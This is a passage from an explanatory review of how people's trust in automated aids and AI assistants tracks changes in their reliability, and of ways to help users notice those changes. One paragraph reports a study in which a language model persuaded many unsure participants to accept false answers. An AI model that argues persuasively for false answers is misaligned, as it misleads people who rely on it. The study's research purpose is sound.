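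Occasional checks can break this deadlock, but slowly, and the clerk has no particular reason to make them. Suppose the clerk's estimate has fallen to 60 per cent and the learning rate is 0.05. After the repair, the clerk needs to check about 14 claims on average before the estimate rises back above 75 per cent. At three claims a day, this would take about five working days if the clerk checked every claim, and more than nine weeks if the clerk checked one in ten.

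The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where Rittenberg and colleagues work, explains their result in a similar way. It says that users of the 50 per cent aid probably learned quickly that their own judgement was better, and then became less and less likely to check the aid's performance. Since they got no feedback, they had no other way of finding out that it had improved. This fits Gao and Lee's simulations, in which operators went back to repaired automation only if they could observe it without using it. It fits less well with the same participants' rising accuracy, which shows that they didn't ignore the aid completely.

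Distrust can also lead people to check automation more closely. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 people steered a drifting circle to a target while a detector warned them of possible threats in drone photographs. They could accept each warning or switch to another screen to check the photographs themselves. The researchers grouped participants by how their trust changed over 100 trials. One group, the "disbelievers", had very low trust in the detector and were the least likely to follow it without checking, so they would have been well placed to notice if it had improved.

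Whether distrustful people notice an improvement therefore depends on whether they check the aid's advice or work without it. Checking usually takes time, as in the drone task, where every switch between screens took half a second and left the circle unattended. Under heavier pressure, people with the same distrust might turn the aid off.

### The 70 per cent threshold

Rittenberg and colleagues advise that automation should be about 70 per cent reliable when people first use it, though they say this may vary between applications. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who estimated the reliability below which people perform worse with an aid than without one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives a range of 70 to 75 per cent.

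The threshold varies by task because it depends on how well people do alone. Always following a program that is right 72 per cent of the time helps a colleague who is right 60 per cent of the time alone, but not the clerk. The number of possible answers also matters, as it did with the six types of ship.

A single percentage can also conceal which of an aid's outputs are useful. In Chung and Yang's least reliable condition, the detector was right on 62 of 100 trials. Its "danger" warnings were correct only eight times out of 44, but its "clear" messages were correct 54 times out of 56. In the 70 per cent condition, "clear" was right only 30 times out of 40. A user who wanted to know when it was safe to skip the photographs was therefore better off with the detector below the threshold. (Threats were also much rarer in the 62 per cent condition, which accounts for much of this difference.)

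Some researchers have found a similar figure for trust itself. Yu et al. (2019) report that trust rose during use when a system was more than 70 per cent accurate and fell when it was less accurate. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply something close to this. If each success adds $g$ points of trust and each error removes $l$, trust holds steady on average at a reliability of

$$r = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

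Among people who gave a wrong answer both before and after the advice, $g$ was 1.6 and $l$ was 4.2, so the balance is at 72 per cent. Among those who were right both times, it is at 76 per cent.

But the turning point could also be about 70 per cent because people initially expect roughly that level of accuracy. Yu et al. found that trust began at different levels and then approached the system's accuracy. People who learn this way gain trust in an aid that is more accurate than they expected and lose trust in one that is less accurate. If most people expect an aid to be right about 70 per cent of the time, the turning point will be about 70 per cent, and telling them to expect 90 per cent would move it to 90. Yang and colleagues' participants scored about 70 out of 100 on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, but it did not measure how accurate they expected the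 aid to be.

The Dalhousie results are evidence against a simple threshold of current reliability above which people trust an aid. The aid that started at 50 per cent passed 70 per cent in the third block and became perfect in the sixth, but trust in it did not recover. If 70 per cent matters, it seems to matter most at the start, when people decide whether the aid deserves their attention. A trial that randomly assigned people to aids starting at 55, 65 or 75 per cent would test this better than the existing results, which cover only two starting points.

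### More accurate, with new kinds of error

So far, better reliability has meant fewer errors of the same kind, but software updates often remove some errors and introduce others. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that it is dependable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor's decisions about some of those patients may get worse, even though the new version is more accurate overall.

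To test this, the researchers built a game in which online workers sorted 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin, or decline it and get a perfect answer but no reward. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. Its errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square, so workers could make money by learning the rule.

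At the 75th object, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Workers earned more than they would have without the update if it introduced no new errors, but less if it did, because they had to learn where Marvin now made mistakes.

An extreme case shows how this can happen. A worker who knows the old rule perfectly accepts advice only on the 80 objects in 100 where Marvin is right, and earns 320 cents. Suppose the new version is wrong on only 15 objects, but all of them are among those 80. The worker still accepts advice on the same 80, gets 65 right and 15 wrong, and earns 20 cents. The advice this worker uses was always right and is now wrong on almost one object in five, so the worker is correct to lose trust in it, even though overall reliability has gone up.

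Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, giving the second model in each pair 25 times as much data. The second model always performed better overall, but the scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates involve such a large increase in data, so typical updates may introduce fewer new errors than these did.

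An update with a high score can still do harm. In the hospital example, the old version was right in 95 of 100 cases. Even if every error of the new version is new, it still gets at least 93 of those 95 right, for a score of about 0.98. But the harm all falls on a group of patients for whom the doctor had stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for an individual user, which requires only that the new version stay correct in cases where the old one was right and that user trusted it.

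Developers can reduce new errors by training the new version with an extra penalty for mistakes on cases that the old version got right. In tests, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a very strong one reduced accuracy more.

### Trust in newer AI models

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to assume that systems improve, and often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. This is the reverse of the asymmetry found at Dalhousie. Someone who expects each version to be better than the last will be slow to notice a decline and will gain little further trust from a real improvement.

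Experiments with language models suggest a similar ceiling on trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model tried to persuade people over several rounds. A record of being helpful made it only modestly more successful, because trust started so high that it had little room to grow. In the last round without feedback, the model changed the minds of 89 per cent of people who had been unsure of their answer and 44 per cent of those who had been confident.

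A bad record had less effect than studies of older aids might suggest. Some participants learned that the model had argued for a false answer four rounds in a row, yet on its next attempt it still persuaded 61 per cent of those who had little confidence in their own answer. Persuasion fell to 21 per cent, not significantly above chance, only among those who were already very confident. The insect experts, by contrast, gave up on a classifier after a run of errors and stayed sceptical when it improved. The difference probably depends largely on whether people have a good alternative, since an unsure person who rejects the model's answer can only guess.

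None of these experiments followed the same people as a model improved, so they show where trust starts more clearly than how it rises. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research suggesting that trust responds to whether outcomes match expectations, not just to the outcomes. If so, users would not trust a model more after it improved exactly as they expected. The same paper notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use, which makes studies of improving models hard to compare.

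### When caution pays

Unequal learning usually leaves the clerk with fewer correct answers. With rates of 0.05 and 0.15, the estimate for a 90 per cent program hovers around 75, the same as the clerk's own accuracy. The clerk would then handle perhaps half of the claims by hand and lose seven or eight correct answers in every 100. A clerk with a single rate of 0.05 loses about two correct answers each time the program suddenly drops to 60 per cent. Even if unequal rates prevented that loss entirely, they would help only if such drops came at least about once every 27 claims.

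Refusing all of an aid's advice can be better than accepting it, even if the aid is usually right, when a wrong recommendation does more harm than a right one does good. With the payments in Bansal and colleagues' game, a user who accepts all advice earns an average of 2 cents per object if the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, but loses 4 if it is right 60 per cent of the time. If an aid switches between these levels and the user cannot tell which one applies, refusing all its advice is the better policy when it spends more than a third of its time at the lower level. If a wrong answer cost 100 cents instead of 16, refusal would be better even with an aid that stayed at 90 per cent.

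Caution also does more harm the longer it lasts. A user who doubts a repaired aid for a week loses a week's benefit, but one who has stopped observing it can keep missing that benefit for as long as the aid stays in service. This loss is easy to overlook because it is help the user never received, whereas accepting an aid's error leaves a visible mistake.

The asymmetry also does not protect people who cannot recognise errors. The novices in Nourani and colleagues' experiment could not tell one butterfly from another, so 21 wrong names in a row looked much like 19 right ones to them. They greatly overestimated the classifier whichever answers came first, and their trust did not change significantly over the session.

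## Helping users notice that reliability has changed

The novices in the insect experiment could not learn from errors they did not recognise. Someone could have told them the correct names, shown them the classifier's recent accuracy, or warned them when it changed. Researchers have tested immediate feedback while an aid's reliability rose or fell in steps. The main tests of second sources and of prompts used a single failure or a sudden drop, so they provide less evidence about slow declines.

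### Showing users the correct answers

With immediate feedback, users don't have to spot errors themselves. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, however, trust did not follow the aid's rising or falling reliability even though users received feedback after every trial. The group that began with a perfect aid gave higher trust ratings throughout, even in the last block, when its aid was no better than chance and the other group's aid was perfect.

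The researchers conclude that feedback stabilised trust, because trust had fallen in both groups in the earlier Dalhousie experiment, which gave no feedback. But every participant in the new experiment received feedback. They were also paid online workers, whereas most of the earlier participants were students, so the difference in trust may have nothing to do with feedback. Participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability, but this does not show that they noticed the changes, because someone who accepts all of an aid's advice is right exactly as often as the aid.

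Trust ratings may also miss effects on perceived reliability. In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) asked about both. Two groups of ten people identified targets with the help of automation whose reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time. One group received feedback on the automation's performance, and the other received feedback on their own performance. Feedback on the automation helped people adjust their estimates of its reliability sooner, especially when the change was large and long. It made no difference to their trust ratings or performance, although a modest effect could easily go undetected with groups of ten. People may therefore notice a change in reliability without changing their trust ratings or how they use the aid.

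### Checking a random sample

At work, finding the correct answer usually takes time, so the insurance clerk's department could recheck a random sample of claims, including those the program marked as valid.

Users can detect a change in reliability sooner by pooling their checks. A clerk who checks one claim in five needs nearly six weeks to detect a jump in errors from 10 to 30 per cent, while ten clerks who pool their checks would need about three working days. Pooling works less well when a fault affects only some users, as when Anthropic's servers repeatedly misrouted the same people's requests. If the program's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent for one clerk in ten, the pooled figure drops by only three percentage points.

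A cheaper method is to run the program every week on 200 old claims with known answers. This would reveal a bad software update, and a faulty scanner if someone rescanned the forms. It would miss the five-month decline, because the program still does well on the old kinds of claim.

### Adding a second source

Comparing an aid with something else can expose an error before anyone knows the right answer. In a simulated air traffic control experiment, 192 people used one or both of two aids, and the automation failed once. The simpler aid highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would narrowly miss each other, and left the participant to resolve the conflicts. The more advanced aid resolved them itself.

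When only the advanced aid failed, people who also had the simpler one noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the advanced aid alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When both aids failed, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with the advanced aid alone. Participants seem to have relied on the highlighting to decide where to look.

Whether the second aid helps overall therefore depends on how often the two fail together. If the simpler aid also fails in a fraction $q$ of the advanced aid's failures, the average change in the miss rate, in points, is

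$$-8(1-q) + 15q = 23q - 8$$

This is negative only if $q$ is less than about 35 per cent. The threshold is rough, since 8 points is only about four people if the groups were equal in size. In practice $q$ can be high, as it was on the *Royal Majesty*, where the position alarm became useless when the GPS signal failed.

The air traffic experiment tested a single failure, but a second source could also reveal a slow decline, because the two sources would disagree more often. Suppose a simpler program is right on 80 per cent of claims and its errors are unrelated to the main program's. While the main program is right on 90 per cent of claims, the two agree on 74 per cent. If the main program's accuracy falls to 60 per cent, they agree on only 56 per cent. The department could see this drop in agreement without knowing any correct answers, though it could not tell from the disagreements alone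 which program had got worse. And if engineers had built both programs from the same old claims, the two might decline together and keep agreeing.

### Showing the aid's confidence

Many aids can estimate how likely each output is to be correct. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots benefit from seeing that estimate. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches using an aid to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence on a display.

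Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The aid's confidence varied with conditions in this experiment, so the results do not show whether pilots would notice a lasting decline in reliability.

In principle, confidence displays could help users notice that reliability has changed. Suppose the claims program is right on 95 per cent of familiar claims and 50 per cent of new kinds, and displays those figures as its confidence. When its overall reliability is 90 per cent, about 89 per cent of claims are familiar. When its reliability has fallen to 60 per cent, only about 22 per cent are. The clerk would see a confidence of 50 per cent more often, and average confidence would fall with true reliability, even if nobody checked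 a claim.

Displaying confidence helps users notice a change only if the program can detect unfamiliar claims. If it can't, it may display a confidence of 95 for every claim even as its accuracy falls. In an online image classification task, people trusted models with high confidence and low accuracy less, but they also performed worse and took longer to decide when using them.

### Choosing which percentage to show

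A single accuracy figure leaves out which outputs are reliable. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of describing a threat detector to 60 students. The students steered and looked for threats at the same time, as in Chung and Yang's later drone experiment. The detector was right 74 per cent of the time in one block and 90 per cent in another.

| Figures shown | Figures for the 74% detector | Silences accepted without checking, 74% detector | Silences accepted without checking, 90% detector |
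|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Right 74% of the time | 47% | 80% |
| Predictive values | Right in 54% of warnings and 92% of silences | 84% | 91% |
| Detection rates | Warns of 87% of threats and stays silent for 69% of safe scenes | 38% | 60% |

People who saw the detection rates scored worst on the two tasks combined, because they spent too much time checking photographs. To work out from these rates what a warning or a silence means, a user also has to know how common threats are. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that recognises 95 per cent of threats and correctly clears 95 per cent of safe bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, only 16 per cent of the scanner's alarms are real.

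Predictive values are easier to use, but they go out of date when threats become more or less common. If the share of scenes with a threat fell from 30 to 10 per cent, the weaker detector's warnings would be right only 23 per cent of the time instead of 54, although the detector had not changed. Its overall accuracy would fall only from 74 to 70 per cent, so a user who saw just that figure would have little reason to treat warnings differently. Du and colleagues told participants the figures before each block and kept the detector's reliability constant within it, so their results show which figures people use well but not whether people would notice if those figures changed.

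### How many outputs to average

A display that averages every output since installation hides a recent fall. After 1,000 outputs at 90 per cent and another 100 at 60, it would still show 87. The alternative is to average only the last $w$ outputs, called the window:

$$\bar x_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} x_{t-i}$$

A shorter window drops old successes sooner, but its average fluctuates more. If reliability is steady at $r$, the average over $w$ outputs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/w}$. The table shows roughly how many outputs pass before the average is two standard deviations below 90%, assuming each new outcome equals its expected value.

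| Window | Chance variation at 90% | Sudden fall from 90% to 60% | Steady fall over 300 outputs | Steady fall over 900 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 outputs | 6.7 points | 9 | 144 | 412 |
| 50 outputs | 4.2 points | 14 | 109 | 279 |
| 100 outputs | 3.0 points | 20 | 110 | 230 |
| 200 outputs | 2.1 points | 28 | 130 | 227 |

The shortest window is best for a sudden fall. For the clerk's five-month decline, which takes 300 claims, a window of 50 or 100 is better. The 20-output average has to fall further before the drop stands out from chance variation, while the 200-output average still contains too many claims from before the decline. For a decline three times as slow, the two longest windows are best. The shortest window also produces many false drops. With an aid that stays at 90 per cent, the last 20 outputs contain five or more errors about 4 per cent of the time.

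No single averaging window suits every kind of change, so a display could show a short and a long average side by side, much as the two-speed rule keeps a fast and a slow estimate. It should also show the aid's accuracy when it was new, because the program's reliability falls by only about 1.5 points a week during the five-month decline.

### Automatic warnings

Software can also monitor the record, for instance with CUSUM, and warn the user. It keeps checking when a person would be bored or busy, but it needs data on which outputs were wrong. If the department learns the right answer to each claim four weeks late, the clerk handles about 60 more claims before the software can detect a change, so a jump in errors that would take 17 claims to detect takes 77. If the department learns the answer only when a customer complains, the software will probably overlook missed frauds, because few customers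 complain when an insurer pays them.

Software can avoid this problem by monitoring the claims instead of the verdicts. It could tell users when many of this month's claims differ from those that engineers used to build the program. In the five-month decline, that warning might come long before anyone confirmed an error. However, the software would also warn users about new kinds of claim that the program could judge easily, and it would miss a change in fraudsters' methods if the forms looked the same.

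False warnings are hard to avoid when real changes are rare. Suppose the program's reliability really drops once every 1,000 claims. If CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 250 claims, only about one warning in five is true. A higher alarm level, with a false alarm only every 750 claims, raises that share to about 43 per cent with a fairly small increase in delay. The change is probably worthwhile, because users also learn how reliable the warnings are. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, cite a study of anaesthesia by Seagull and Sanderson, in which health workers took many alarms to be false and ignored them. Users who treat reliability warnings the same way will also ignore the true ones.

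### Prompts at the moment of choice

A warning might work better if it appears just when the user is about to rely on the aid too much. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, infer overtrust from choices, without asking for a rating. Write $s$ for the user's true accuracy when working alone and $\hat s$ for the user's own estimate of it. Under their definition, the user overtrusts the aid when

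$$\hat r > \hat s \quad\text{and}\quad s > r$$

Overtrust here means that the user believes the aid performs better than they do, when in fact the user performs better. The system treats the choice to use the aid as a sign of that belief, but needs separate information about which actually performs better. A clerk who overrates the program but would do worse without it is not overtrusting it, and so needs no prompt.

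Participants in the experiment flew a simulated drone to inspect a road for potholes, either by eye or with the drone's automatic inspection. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the automatic inspection's reliability dropped from 90 to 50 per cent. An on-screen indicator showed everyone the drop. Participants in four of the five groups also received a prompt if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had used it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

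| Prompt | Manual inspections before the storm | Manual inspections later in the storm | Accuracy later in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea," was the only prompt that led to significantly more manual inspections than no prompt. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked best because it referred to the choice, whereas the other prompts signalled only that something was wrong.

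The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they are about as large as the extra manual inspections should produce. People were right on about 88 per cent of manual inspections late in the storm. At that rate, doing 22 and 63 per cent of inspections manually would give accuracies of 58 and 74 per cent, close to the measured 60 and 72. A larger worry is that the results leave out 78 of the 194 people who joined, mostly because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

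Without a prompt, people in the drone experiment hardly responded to the reliability indicator, which seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's results. However, every participant had the indicator, so its own effect is unknown. The pilots also had 28 approaches to learn what the confidence display meant, while the drone users had only a few minutes. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that monitoring constant displays can also increase workload, and describes a later method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, that shows confidence information selectively.

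The experiment tested one sudden drop, and the system was given its size because the researchers had set it. During an unannounced decline, a system would first have to measure the aid's reliability, which takes time. In the five-month case, the program becomes worse than the clerk after 150 claims. A monitor that averages the last 50 claims would lag by about 25 more, and the prompts could begin only then. The system could also misclassify a sensible choice as overtrust, because manual inspection took longer and a user in a hurry may accept lower accuracy to save time. To account for this, Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the user's accuracy by a factor that reflects how willing the user is to do the task by hand.

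### Estimating what the user believes

Lebiere and colleagues take a different approach, which is to simulate the user. Their model stores each experience with the automation as a memory of what the screen showed, what the user chose and what happened. How easily a memory comes to mind depends on its activation:

$$A = \ln\Big(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\Big) + \text{noise}$$

Here $t_j$ is the time since the $j$th occasion on which the user formed or used that memory. An occasion four times as long ago adds half as much to the sum. The model then estimates reliability by blending the remembered outcomes, giving more weight to active memories and to situations like the present one. For automation that was right 70 per cent of the time, the model's average estimates were between 77 and 81 per cent, depending on the display. Human ratings averaged between 74 and 82.

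The simulated users searched aerial images for a target. They could take an instant hint from the automation or wait five seconds for one from a human commander, who was always right. Lebiere and colleagues then added failures that lowered the automation's reliability from 70 to about 63 per cent. With a display that showed only the age of the automation's data, the simulated users chose the commander on 28 per cent of trials without the extra failures, 40 per cent when the failures came at random throughout, and 49 per cent when they came in the first third. Failures in the middle third had much the same effect as failures spread throughout, so bunching made little difference in the model unless the failures came before the user had built up any trust. Neither the bunched nor the spread-out failures represent a slow decline, since the spread-out ones came at a constant rate from the start.

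Lebiere and colleagues suggest using the model to keep a user's trust calibrated. A system could give the model the same experiences as the user and show the user the aid's true record whenever the model's estimate was far from it. They have not tested such a system on people, and individual differences would make it hard to build. In the ship experiments, individual answers varied widely around even the best model's estimates, so the system could easily show the record to someone whose own estimate was already right.

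### Announcing updates and delaying release

A provider that deliberately changes an aid can tell users. Expecting change can help, as it did in the experiment with the box of rings. But a vague notice may do little. The Dalhousie participants knew that the aid's accuracy might differ at each new location, yet their trust in the aid that improved from 50 per cent still fell.

A useful notice would specify what has changed and for which cases. The doctor whose hospital program became more accurate overall but worse for elderly patients needs to know to check those patients again. A notice that gave only the higher overall accuracy could do harm by encouraging the doctor to check less. Providers can also announce only the changes they know about. Anthropic could announce that Claude Code would spend less effort by default, but not the bug that deleted earlier reasoning. A decline caused by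 new kinds of claim involves no update, so there is no obvious day to announce it.

An even earlier step is to withhold an aid until it is good enough, as the Dalhousie researchers advise. The insurance department could run the program in the background and compare its verdicts with the correct answers before showing any verdicts to clerks. If the program is right 80 per cent of the time, about 64 claims would put its measured accuracy two standard errors above the suggested 70 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it beats a clerk who is right 75 per cent of the time would take about 256 claims, or four months of one clerk's work. The trial would also provide the starting figure for a later display.

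A good start can make a later decline harder to notice. Tan and colleagues found that people needed more evidence before they reported a decline in an aid that had started at 90 per cent than in one that had started at 75. In Lebiere and colleagues' simulations, making the automation more reliable at first reduced use of the commander from 28 to 16 per cent of trials with the age display, and most of that reduction came when the automation was likely to be wrong. A department that waits for a good program could therefore show clerks some of the program's mistakes when introducing it. Similar preparation in the driving simulator did not noticeably lower people's initial trust.
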